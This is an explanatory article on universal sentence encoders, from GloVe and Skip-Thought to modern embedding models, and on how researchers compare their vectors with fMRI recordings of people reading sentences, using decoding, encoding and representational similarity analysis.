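# Universal sentence representations and human sentence processing

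## Sentence vectors, brain scans and how they are compared

A sentence encoder is a computer model, usually a neural network, that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers called a sentence vector or embedding. Engineers design some encoders so that the same vector can be used for many language tasks, from classifying reviews to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Does such a vector resemble how a reader's brain represents the same sentence?

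In *Does the brain represent words?*, Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) found that brain scans predicted the vectors of universal sentence encoders better than those of networks trained for one narrow task. They suggested from this that the brain does represent words to some degree. But vectors and brain scans share no units, so the results depend heavily on how researchers compare them.

### From word vectors to sentence vectors

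Word vectors came before sentence vectors. They rely on the fact that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. "Doctor" and "nurse", for example, both tend to appear near "hospital". GloVe, a widely used method, counts how often words occur near each other in a very large collection of text and compresses those counts into 300 numbers per word. Another method, word2vec, produces its 300 numbers by learning to predict a word from the words around it.

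The individual numbers carry no labels. What matters is where words lie relative to each other, and researchers usually measure that with cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

The simplest sentence vector is the average of the vectors of the sentence's content words. Averaging discards word order, so "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" get identical vectors. Representations that ignore word order are called bag of words. Other encoders compute a vector for the whole sentence directly, and this vector can in principle represent who thanked whom. Skip-Thought, for example, learns to encode a sentence as 4,800 numbers that contain enough information to reconstruct the sentences before and after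 it.

### What a brain scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. Active neurons use oxygen, and the body responds by sending more fresh blood than they need. The scanner detects the resulting change separately in each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across that contains a great many neurons. A scan of the whole brain is a list of numbers, about 200,000 of them in the data that most of this research uses.

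The blood signal that the scanner measures lags behind neural activity by seconds and is spread over several more. In the experiments described below, the scanner took one image of the brain every two seconds, while sentences of about twelve words stayed on the screen for four seconds, with a four-second pause after each. Participants therefore read about six words between one image and the next, and the responses to all of them overlapped. Researchers fit the expected shape of the blood response to the recording, which gives them one number per voxel for each sentence. These numbers, which the literature calls the brain's response to a sentence, reflect the sentence as a whole and don't show how the response changed from word to word. They also include the response to whatever else the reader was thinking about in those seconds.

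The fMRI signal also tracks neural activity less closely than researchers long assumed. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use directly, along with the ordinary fMRI signal, in 40 people who did mental arithmetic or recalled their own past. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This matters less for comparisons with sentence vectors, which need only a signal that differs reliably from one sentence to another, whether it rises or falls. But it is risky to read a stronger signal as more neural activity.

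The brain areas most relevant here are the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond selectively to language. To find the network, researchers compare the response to sentences with the response to lists of pronounceable nonwords and keep the voxels that respond more to sentences. They have to do this for each person because the exact locations vary. The result is stable within a person. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports that six different reading tasks picked out the same voxels in 52 participants. The same areas show little or no response to arithmetic, music or logic, according to the studies reviewed in *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*.

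Researchers are still studying how far the language network extends. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, scanned 772 people and found 17 further areas that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Even with these areas included, language-selective tissue took up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

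### The Pereira data

Most studies in this field reuse the recordings from *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018). The researchers wanted a system that could recover the meaning of a text on any topic from a reader's brain scan, and they published the data from all three of their experiments.

Experiment 1 used single words. The team sorted about 30,000 common words into 200 clusters by their GloVe vectors, discarded 20 clusters that made little sense, and picked one word by hand from each of the rest. Sixteen people saw these 180 words in three settings (inside a sentence, next to a picture, and surrounded by related words), with four to six repetitions of each.

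Experiment 2, which later authors use most, moved to sentences. It has 384 sentences in 96 passages of four sentences each, with four passages on each of 24 topics. The musical instruments topic, for instance, has passages on the clarinet, accordion, piano and violin. Eight of the sixteen participants read the passages. Experiment 3 has 243 sentences in 72 passages of three or four sentences, with three passages on each of 24 new topics, and six people read them. A third of its passages are short narratives, such as an account of a fall on a ski slope.

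Each reader went through every passage three times, one sentence at a time. Most language experiments present each sentence only once, but repetition lets researchers separate the response to a sentence from the noise.

These data have limits that affect every study that uses them. The samples are small, with eight and six readers, and Pereira and colleagues gave priority to people whose scans had decoded well in experiment 1, so scores are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen readers. The sentences in experiment 2 are also all encyclopedic statements about concrete things, such as "Piranhas have very sharp teeth and are opportunistic carnivores", and little in them depends on subtle grammar.

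### Decoding: from the scan to the vector

Decoding predicts the sentence vector from the brain activity. The usual tool is ridge regression, which treats each number in the vector as a weighted sum of voxel responses. Let X be a table with one row per brain image and one column per voxel, and let z be the list of true values for one dimension of the vectors. Ridge regression looks for the weights b and the constant b₀ that minimise

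‖Xb + b₀ − z‖² + λ‖b‖²

The left-hand term is the prediction error. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty the method would fail here, because Pereira and colleagues had 180 training images and used 5,000 voxels. With so many more weights than examples, infinitely many combinations of weights would fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. The penalty favours combinations that spread small weights over many voxels, which tend to predict more accurately on new scans.

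To build the original decoder, the team selected the 5,000 voxels for each reader that were most informative about the vectors of the 180 words. They fitted 300 regressions to the single-word scans, one for each dimension of the GloVe vectors. They then used these regressions to predict 300 numbers for each sentence from the scans in the sentence experiments, which covered new topics, were recorded in other sessions and were not used in the fitting. They treated the average of the GloVe vectors of the sentence's content words as the correct answer.

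Later studies kept the ridge regression and changed the training. Gauthier and Ivanova fitted their decoders to the 384 sentences themselves, one decoder for each pairing of a reader s with a model m:

J(s, m) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖r(xᵢ, s)ᵀθ − r(xᵢ, m)‖² + α‖θ‖²

Here r(xᵢ, s) is the reader's scan for sentence xᵢ, r(xᵢ, m) is the model's vector for it, θ holds the weights, and α plays the same role as λ. Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, first compressed each scan from about 200,000 numbers to 256. They then split the sentences into eight parts and, for each part, fitted a decoder to the other seven and tested it on the one left out.

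Testing on unseen material is essential. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out, a decoder with many weights can succeed on fresh scans of familiar stimuli merely because any two stimuli produce different patterns somewhere. Only success on new stimuli suggests that the decoder has caught something general. (How different the new sentences need to be from the old ones became a dispute of its own, since neighbours from one passage have a lot in common.)

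#### Pairwise accuracy

A predicted vector never matches the true one exactly, so researchers ask whether it lies closer to the right sentence than to a wrong one. Balabin, Liuzzi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Neural Fit Approaches for Sentence Embedding Model Paradigms*, give the usual formula. For two sentences i and j with true vectors y, predicted vectors ŷ and a distance D,

acc(i, j) = 1 if D(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + D(ŷⱼ, yⱼ) < D(ŷᵢ, yⱼ) + D(ŷⱼ, yᵢ), and 0 otherwise

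Pairwise accuracy is the average of acc(i, j) over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and chance is 0.5.

The piranha sentence and "An accordion is a portable musical instrument with two keyboards" can serve as an example, with invented distances. The vector decoded from the accordion scan is 0.60 from the accordion sentence's vector and 0.80 from the piranha sentence's. The vector decoded from the piranha scan is 0.70 from the piranha sentence's vector and 0.65 from the accordion sentence's. The distances add up to 1.30 for the correct matching and 1.45 for the swapped one, so the pair counts as correct, even though the vector decoded from the piranha scan is closer to the accordion sentence's vector. Pereira and colleagues used a slightly different rule, under which the smallest of the four distances must belong to a correct match. The pair counts as correct under that rule too.

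The layering of topics, passages and sentences allowed them to make the test progressively harder:

| The two sentences come from | Such pairs in experiment 2 | Accuracy, experiment 2 | Accuracy, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| different topics | 70,656 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| different passages on one topic | 2,304 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| the same passage | 576 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The bottom row is the most impressive result, because two sentences about an accordion share most of their subject matter and the decoder still told them apart about two times in three. Sentence length does not explain the results either, because accuracy stayed roughly level however much the two sentences differed in their number of content words. It rose slightly only for the few pairs with the largest differences.

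#### Average rank

Average rank sets each prediction against all the candidates at once. For every sentence, the researcher sorts the true vectors of all n sentences by their distance from the predicted vector ẑᵢ and notes the position of the right one:

average rank = (1/n) Σᵢ rank(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)

Gauthier and Ivanova count ranks from 0, so a perfect decoder scores 0, and they average the scores over readers. With 384 candidates, random ordering puts the right sentence halfway down the list on average, at about 192. Their best models reached a mean rank of roughly 100, about 26% of the way down.

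Pereira and colleagues report the same information on a scale where higher is better:

rank accuracy = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (n − 1)

with ranks counted from 1. Their decoder scored 0.76 in experiment 2, and a mean rank of 100 on the other scale converts to 0.74.

A mean rank of 100 is far better than chance but a long way from identifying the exact sentence from a scan. For comparison, a decoder that could always tell which half of the 384 sentences contained the right one, but ordered the sentences within each half at random, would have a mean rank of about 96. A decoder that always put the sixteen sentences of the right topic first, in random order, would score 7.5. Real decoders presumably combine many weak cues and do not work like either of these. Mean rank mostly reflects how well a decoder gets the broad subject right, because 368 of the 383 wrong candidates for any sentence come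 from other topics.

In the original study, Pereira and colleagues also replaced the averaged word vectors with Skip-Thought vectors. The scores were virtually the same, so an encoder that takes word order into account did no better than one that ignores it. They warned that ridge regression suits Skip-Thought poorly because the distribution of values varies so much across its dimensions, so the similar scores may reflect the regression more than the brain. They also compared decoding from different parts of the brain. In experiment 2, rank accuracy was 0.70 using only voxels in the language network, 0.62 using only those in visual areas, and 0.76 using the whole brain. The language network did best for its size, but the information was spread widely.

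### Encoding: from the vector to the scan

Encoding runs the regression the other way and predicts brain activity from the sentence vector. If X now holds the sentence vectors and Y the scans, the ridge version minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and each voxel gets its own column of weights in W.

The best-known example is Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, who tested 43 language models on the Pereira sentences and on two other sets of recordings. They fitted a linear regression on 80% of the sentences, predicted each voxel's response to the remaining 20%, and repeated this five times so that every sentence had a turn in the test set. For each voxel in the language network they correlated predicted with measured responses. They then took the median over a reader's voxels and the median of those values over readers. (They count nine readers in experiment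 2, where Pereira and colleagues report eight.)

The correlation r that comes out of this is always low, because fMRI is noisy and even a flawless model could not predict noise. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach on the data. Schrimpf and colleagues did it by treating other people as the model. They predicted one reader's responses from those of k other readers, using the same regression, and extrapolated to an unlimited number of readers:

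c = lim c(k) as k → ∞

brain score = r / c

where c(k) is the correlation that k other readers achieve. For the Pereira data, c came to 0.32.

This ceiling affects how to read the main result of the 2021 study, that the best models explained nearly 100% of what could be explained. On the Pereira data, a brain score of 100% means a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and measured responses, so the predictions account for around a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32 squared is 0.10). A score of 50% means a correlation of 0.16, which accounts for under 3% of the variation, a quarter of what a score of 100% accounts for. The other two datasets had lower ceilings, 0.17 and 0.20. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the visual system of monkeys.

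The ceiling is an estimate based on a handful of people. Because it is calculated by predicting one person's brain responses from other people's, anything consistent in one reader but absent in the rest is treated as noise. A model that scores 100% predicts a reader about as well as a very large pool of other readers would, but it may still miss patterns specific to that reader.

### Comparing similarities instead

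Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of sentences are similar in both, without making predictions. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which is possible even though the cities differ enormously in size.

The researcher first computes the distance between the model's vectors for every pair of sentences and arranges the results in a table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes such a table as a record of which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. A second table holds the distances between the brain's response patterns for the same pairs. The score is the correlation between the two tables, usually a rank correlation, which uses only the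 order of the distances.

Suppose a model puts sentences about a clarinet and an accordion 0.2 apart, the accordion and a butterfly 0.8 apart, and the clarinet and the butterfly 0.9 apart. If the corresponding distances in the brain are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, even though the brain's distances hardly differ.

Regression can amplify the useful dimensions of a vector and shrink the rest, whereas RSA in this basic form uses the vector unchanged, so the two methods can disagree sharply. Balabin and colleagues applied both to experiment 2, using whole passages instead of single sentences. An OpenAI embedding model that they label GPT-3 reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.632 in encoding the language network, almost level with Skip-Thought at 0.636. In RSA, its correlation with the language network was only 0.003, while Skip-Thought had the highest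 at 0.082. They explain that longer vectors give the regression more dimensions to use, and vector length did correlate with encoding accuracy across their twelve models. Even the highest RSA correlation is tiny, though, and RSA has no regression to filter out the noise in the scans.

### Why the direction matters

Good decoding means that the content of the sentence vector is present in the brain's response, while good encoding means that the content of the response is present in the vector. Suppose a vector records only the topic of a sentence. If the brain registers topics clearly, decoding will go very well, however much more the brain does with the sentence. Encoding will go badly, because topic alone predicts only a small part of the brain's response. Now suppose a vector contains everything the language network registers, plus a thousand numbers about the spelling of the words. Encoding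 will go very well, since the regression can give the spelling numbers little weight, but decoding will go badly, because most of the vector has no counterpart in the scan.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that decoding can show that a brain region contains some information in a form that a simple readout could use, but that it reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". An encoding model runs in the same direction as the brain, from stimulus to response, and has to account for the whole response, so it can test a theory of how the response comes about. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) similarly concludes that, for a single model, only encoding in experiments that present stimuli supports unambiguous causal statements. Such statements are still far from showing that the brain computes what the model computes. Kriegeskorte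 and Douglas add that researchers can conclude little from the success of any one encoding or decoding model until they have compared it with many others.

The 2018 comparison of sentence encoders used only decoding. Its scores can therefore show that scans contain information about the vectors, but not how much of the brain's response the vectors would explain.

Neither encoding nor decoding reveals which features of a sentence produce the match, partly for a mathematical reason. Rotating the space of sentence vectors turns every dimension into a mixture of the old ones. In encoding, a rotation R replaces X with XR, and the weights RᵀW then give the same predictions as W did before. The penalty does not change either, because rotation preserves length. The score is therefore identical, even though none of the original features is still a dimension of its own. The same is true of decoding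 with a single shared penalty, and of the distances that RSA compares. A good score is evidence for the space as a whole, not for the particular axes chosen to describe it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call treating it as evidence for those axes the "feature fallacy", a term they take from the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen.

Inspecting the fitted weights does not solve the problem. A voxel that carries no information about the sentence can receive a large weight because it shares noise with an informative neighbour and helps to cancel that noise.

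The other part of the reason is that properties of language are correlated. Word vectors reflect meaning, but also word frequency, grammatical category and relations such as the one between "bird" and "sparrow". Pereira and colleagues described their decoder as reading out linguistic meaning. Gauthier and Ivanova objected that the scores fit equally well with the claim that it had captured elements of syntax. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* describes decoding accuracy as an omnibus test, which establishes that a model as a whole works but does not test which variables contribute. To find that out, researchers have to alter the vectors, for example by training an encoder on scrambled sentences, and see whether the score changes.

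## What makes a sentence representation universal

A universal sentence representation is a vector that people can reuse. Conneau and Kiela (2018) write in *SentEval* that such a vector is valuable for its transferability, meaning that it holds information useful for many tasks, including tasks it was not trained on.

In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) tested universality in a way that later researchers adopted. They trained an encoder once and then kept its weights fixed. For each new task, they used it to compute a vector for every sentence and trained a linear classifier on those vectors. To sort film reviews, for example, such a classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and labels the review positive if the total is high enough. They kept the classifier this simple so that its performance would reflect the quality of the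 vectors.

Universality in this sense comes in degrees and depends on which tasks are on the list. It is also weaker than two claims that people might read into the word.

Good transfer across language tasks is not evidence that the tasks need any of the same information. A vector with thousands of numbers can serve two unrelated tasks if different numbers help with each.

The second is that all good encoders converge on one code. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) found that networks with different architectures can produce quite different vectors even when they train on the same task and do about equally well. They trained several networks to judge entailment, then checked whether a classifier could tell from the vector which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It succeeded 87% of the time with one architecture and 29% with another.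 The training task alone clearly doesn't determine the code, though two encoders can still overlap a lot without sharing one.

### Five training objectives

A network learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training task. Information that lowers the loss tends to end up in the vector, but training does nothing to preserve other information. The two sentences from the previous section, "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse", are a good test of each objective because they differ only in who thanked whom.

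GloVe starts from a table of counts, where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j appears near word i. The loss is

Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The vectors w and w̃ represent the two words, the b terms correct for how common each word is, and f reduces the influence of rare pairs. The output is one vector per word. Sentence vectors are made only after training, by averaging the word vectors, so training does not optimize them to represent sentences well.

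Skip-Thought applies the same idea to whole sentences. The training data are 74 million sentences from 11,038 unpublished novels, and each example consists of three consecutive sentences. The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running state. Its final state after the middle sentence is the sentence vector h. Two decoders then generate the next and the previous sentence word by word, using h, and training maximises

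Σₜ log P(wₜ in the next sentence | earlier words, h) + Σₜ log P(wₜ in the previous sentence | earlier words, h)

This task is demanding and partly impossible. In one training example, a man named Sami has become a different person, and in the next sentence he stands barefoot without his Ray-Bans. No model could predict the sunglasses from a representation of the first sentence. A rough sense of topic and tone probably helps predict more of the words in the next sentence than the exact relations between people do.

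InferSent, from Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, uses labelled data instead. Its main training set has 570,000 pairs of sentences that people wrote and labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. That a girl is riding on a carousel, for instance, entails that the carousel is moving. The encoder turns the first sentence into a vector u and the second into a vector v, without access to the other sentence in either case. A small classifier then receives

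(u, v, |u − v|, u * v)

where |u − v| is the size of the difference in each dimension and u * v is the product in each dimension. If u = (2, −1) and v = (2, 3), then |u − v| = (0, 4) and u * v = (4, −3). The two sentences agree in the first dimension, which gives a difference of zero and a positive product, and they clash in the second. The classifier outputs a probability for each of the three labels, and the loss is low when the correct label gets a high probability. A network could also compare the two sentences word by word, but then it would never have to compress either of them into a vector.

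Entailment seems to require the vector to record who did what, since "the nurse thanked the doctor" entails that the doctor was thanked, not that the nurse was. But the network learns this only if the training pairs test it often enough. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) concludes that InferSent vectors can represent some structure of this kind, and that whether they do depends largely on the training data.

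*DisSent* (Nie, Bennett and Goodman, 2017) replaces the human labels with words that writers have already supplied. The network receives two clauses and has to predict the connective between them. "She's late to class" and "she missed the bus" probably go with "because", while "she's good at soccer" and "she missed the goal" go with "but". Nie and colleagues used automatic grammatical analysis to extract 4.7 million such pairs, with 15 connectives, from the same collection of novels used to train Skip-Thought. The classifier receives almost the same features as in InferSent, plus the average of the two vectors. It chose the right connective 67.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% for a classifier that used averaged GloVe vectors. Nobody could score 100%, because more than one connective often fits.

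In *Learning General Purpose Distributed Sentence Representations via Large Scale Multi-task Learning*, Subramanian, Trischler and colleagues (2018) trained the GenSen encoder on several objectives. This recurrent encoder feeds an entailment classifier and separate decoders that generate the next sentence, the previous sentence, a French translation, a German translation and a grammatical parse. Each update uses a randomly chosen generation task, and a round of entailment training follows every ten updates. Each task has its own loss, but all of them adjust the same encoder.

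The table applies each objective to the nurse and the doctor.

| Encoder | What training rewards for this pair | What the vector can lose at little cost |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | nothing beyond the separate words | who thanked whom |
| Skip-Thought | a guess at who speaks or acts next | details with no effect on the neighbouring sentences |
| InferSent | recognising that neither sentence follows from the other | tone, and wording that doesn't change the label |
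| DisSent | recognising that "the doctor had stayed late to help" explains only the nurse's thanks | details that don't affect how two clauses connect |
| GenSen | the same as for Skip-Thought and InferSent, plus two different French translations | much less than in the other cases |

Training on translation most directly requires the vector to encode the difference between these two sentences, because their French translations differ in the same way and the decoder has only the vector to work from. Training on parsing doesn't require this, because both sentences have the same grammatical structure.

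### The narrow models of 2018

Gauthier and Ivanova compared encoders of this kind with three networks that each had a single application. The first was ConvS2S, which translates English into French. Its loss has the same form as Skip-Thought's, with French words in place of the neighbouring sentence. Unlike Skip-Thought, ConvS2S has an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder use a separate vector for each English word whenever it produces a French one. To produce "médecin", for example, it can use the vector for "doctor". Subramanian and colleagues left attention out of GenSen because, they explain, a network with attention doesn't learn a single vector for the whole sentence.

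Training on translation does not by itself explain why ConvS2S is narrow. In the 2018 probing study, Conneau and colleagues trained encoders to translate without attention and found that their vectors held more grammatical information than those of encoders trained on entailment.

The second network matches captions to photographs using order embeddings. This method treats a caption as a more general description than the image, and scores a pair by how far the caption's numbers exceed the image's. The loss requires every correct pair to score better than the wrong pairs by some margin. Only visible details help with this, and a photograph of a nurse and a doctor shaking hands fits both sentences equally well. Specialised training gives only a modest advantage, however. In a standard test of choosing the right caption for a picture, order embeddings ranked it first 46.7% of the time, compared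 with 42.6% for a frozen InferSent encoder that had never been trained on images.

The third network labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its loss depends on almost nothing about a sentence except its tone, and an experiment in the InferSent paper shows the effect. Conneau and colleagues trained the same architecture on film-review sentiment and on entailment, and also tested it with random weights, which only scrambled the input GloVe vectors. Accuracy at sorting questions by type was 85.8% with random weights, 86.0% after sentiment training and 88.7% after entailment training. On a different entailment test, sentiment training scored 83.1%, slightly below the random network's 83.4%. Among the classification tasks, sentiment training helped noticeably only with judging product reviews, a closely related task, where it raised accuracy from 81.3% to 83.7%. It also raised the correlation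 between the sentences' cosine similarities and people's similarity ratings from 0.39 to 0.55, but entailment training raised it to 0.68. The sentiment dataset was much smaller than the entailment one, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

### How researchers score transfer

Conneau and Kiela's SentEval made these comparisons systematic by collecting the tasks that earlier papers had used and supplying one standard procedure for all of them. A classifier receives the sentence vector directly or, for tasks on sentence pairs, usually the same four features as in InferSent's training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks, with results for later encoders from Nie and colleagues and from Subramanian and colleagues.

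| | Film reviews | Product reviews | Subjective or objective | Question type | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 77.4 | 78.7 | 91.2 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| Skip-Thought | 79.4 | 83.1 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 79.5 |
| InferSent | 81.1 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| DisSent | 80.1 | 84.9 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 83.7 |
| GenSen | 82.5 | 87.7 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| Best model trained for the task alone | 83.1 | 86.3 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 84.5 |

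In 2018, networks built for a single task still usually outperformed frozen encoders, but GenSen had already overtaken them on product reviews and entailment. Its advantage came from combining training tasks. When trained only to predict the next sentence, it scored 2.56 points below InferSent, averaged over ten tests. Adding the two translation tasks brought it level, and adding entailment put it 0.99 points ahead. Using the full set of tasks and a larger network increased the lead to only 1.48 points, so the gains were already getting smaller.

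An average of GloVe word vectors ignores word order, yet it comes within six points of the best encoder on film reviews and within three on subjectivity, so these tasks can't require much beyond knowing which words are present. Some encoders' training data is also closer to the tests than the definition of transfer suggests. Nie and colleagues point out that InferSent beats DisSent on the tests that most resemble InferSent's training data. The entailment test in the table, like InferSent's main training set, consists of sentences that people wrote about pictures.

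#### Probing tasks

A transfer score doesn't show what information the classifier used. In a probing task, the classifier instead has to predict one simple property of the sentence. The 2018 probing study has ten such tasks, including predicting the number of words, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether two neighbouring words are swapped.

Averaged word vectors did surprisingly well on some of these. They predicted the tense correctly 89% of the time, mainly because most sentences stick to one tense, so the other verbs indicate the answer. They scored 50.8% on swapped words, which is chance.

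With the InferSent architecture, the encoder scored lower on all ten probes after entailment training than it did with random weights. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 65.1% for detecting swapped words, and from 73.3% to 62.1% for detecting that one noun or verb had been replaced by an unsuitable one. Yet the same study confirmed that entailment was the best training task for transfer. An encoder can evidently become more useful while losing detail about the sentence, presumably because training brings out the features that help with the transfer tasks. Transfer scores therefore do not show how much linguistic information an encoder contains.

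#### From SentEval to MTEB

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB, has largely replaced SentEval. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) tested 33 models on 58 datasets covering 112 languages and eight types of task: classification, clustering, retrieving documents for a query, reordering search results, rating similarity, spotting duplicates, matching translations and scoring summaries. The benchmark family has since expanded, and *BidirLM* (2026) lists a revised English version, a multilingual one with more than 250 languages, and related benchmarks for images and for audio.

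SentEval mostly trains a classifier on an encoder's vectors, and the classifier can give more weight to the useful numbers in a vector and less to the others. MTEB does this only in its classification tasks. Its other tasks compare the vectors more or less as they are, usually by cosine similarity, so the encoder itself must place texts that belong together close to each other.

The performance of BERT, a network that Google trained to fill in missing words, depends on the task. Averaged BERT word vectors score higher than averaged GloVe vectors at classification, 61.7 to 57.3, but lower at similarity ratings, 54.4 to 61.9, and only about half as high at retrieval, 10.6 to 21.6. The BERT vectors contain useful information that the distances between them don't reflect. Brain researchers face the same choice between regression and representational similarity analysis, which compares distances.

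### Training the distances directly

Later encoders therefore train the distances between sentence vectors directly. Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych published Sentence-BERT in 2019. It uses InferSent's method but replaces the recurrent network with BERT. The encoder averages BERT's output vectors for each of two sentences to get u and v, then passes u, v and |u − v| to a classifier that predicts entailment, and training adjusts all of BERT's weights. After training, users discard the classifier and compare sentence vectors by cosine similarity.

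SimCSE, which Tianyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops the classifier altogether and uses a contrastive loss. Every sentence in a batch has a partner, and the network has to pick it out from the partners of all the other sentences:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

Here hᵢ is the vector of sentence i, hᵢ⁺ is the vector of its partner, and the sum runs over all partners in the batch. A smaller τ penalizes near misses more heavily. In the unsupervised version, the partner is the same sentence, passed through the network again with different randomly chosen units switched off. In the supervised version, the partner is a sentence that the first one entails, and the sum also includes a sentence that contradicts the first, as a wrong answer that is especially hard to rule out.

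This loss separates a sentence only from the alternatives in its batch. If "the nurse thanked the doctor" shares a batch with sentences about football and cooking, the network can find its partner from the words alone, without using their order. The network learns to distinguish it from "the doctor thanked the nurse" only if the training data includes such swapped sentences.

The MTEB scores of Muennighoff and colleagues show the effect of contrastive training and how much the results depend on the training pairs. ST5 and GTR, the last two models in the table, start from the same language model and differ only in their final training data. ST5 was trained on entailment pairs and GTR on search queries with matching documents.

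| | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 57.3 | 27.7 | 21.6 | 61.9 |
| BERT average | 61.7 | 30.1 | 10.6 | 54.4 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 62.5 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 74.3 |
| SimCSE, supervised | 67.3 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 79.1 |
| ST5, largest version | 73.4 | 43.7 | 42.2 | 82.6 |
| GTR, largest version | 67.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 78.4 |

SimCSE greatly improved results on similarity ratings, but its retrieval results were about the same as those of averaged GloVe vectors. A researcher who looked only at similarity ratings, as was common at the time, would have called it a great step towards a universal encoder.

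### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

The leading encoders now start from large language models, which learn by predicting the next word and need further training before their vectors are good for comparison. EmbeddingGemma 2, from Google, is a recent example. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe how they built it:

1. They took the weights of a Gemma 4 language model and removed the restriction that each word can draw only on earlier words.
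2. They added steps that average the output vectors of all the words, convert the average to 768 numbers and scale the result to length 1.
3. They trained the model first on text and then on text, images, video and audio together, about 2.9 trillion tokens (word fragments and their equivalents in other media) in all.

The training combines three losses. The first is contrastive, like SimCSE's, with extra wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. The second increases when vectors cluster in one part of the space. The third, distillation, penalises the distance between the model's vector for a text and the vector that a larger Google model, Gemini Embedding 2, gives the same text.

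Two modern encoders may give similar vectors because one was trained to copy the other, a process called distillation, or because both were built from the same model. Octen-Embedding-8B, for example, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, from the Qwen family of language models. Similarity between models like these is weak evidence that the nature of language leads encoders to converge on one code.

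No single model leads on every type of task. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, analysed the multilingual MTEB leaderboard as of 26 December 2025. They included only open models that had not trained on the benchmark's own datasets, and ranked them in 15 ways to see which positions were stable. In five languages, the most reliable model was Qwen3-Embedding-8B for classification and spotting duplicates, bilingual-embedding-large for retrieval, and bge-m3 for matching translations. However, bilingual-embedding-large ranked fairly low at clustering French texts. A few models came close to being good at everything, notably llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which was among the most reliable at clustering, reranking, similarity and translation matching.

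New models have appeared since that snapshot, but the claims made for them are more specific than being the best at everything. For example, Schechter Vera and colleagues report that EmbeddingGemma 2 outperforms models two to twelve times its size. Neuroscientists already use these encoders. In *Cephalonauts One*, Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) chose Qwen3-Embedding-8B for a new collection of brain scans because of its position on the multilingual benchmark.

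Progress has been uneven across tasks. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) compared the top models at the time with an older baseline. Most more than doubled the baseline's retrieval score, while the gain at judging pairs of texts was only 15% to 20%.

### The case against a single vector

One objection is that a five-word sentence and a fifty-word sentence get the same number of dimensions. Subramanian and colleagues themselves doubted that a fixed-length vector can always hold a sentence's entire meaning, and they hoped only to capture some characteristics useful for a variety of tasks.

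A universal vector needs to keep information in a form that simple methods can use, which is harder than just storing it, so capacity may not be the main obstacle. The 2018 probing study includes an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence from the vector, which pushes it to store the whole sentence there. A classifier could identify the sentence's length from this vector 99% of the time. But it could identify which of the 1,000 test words the sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for a plain average of word vectors. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the vector does contain this information, but in a form too complicated for the classifier to extract.

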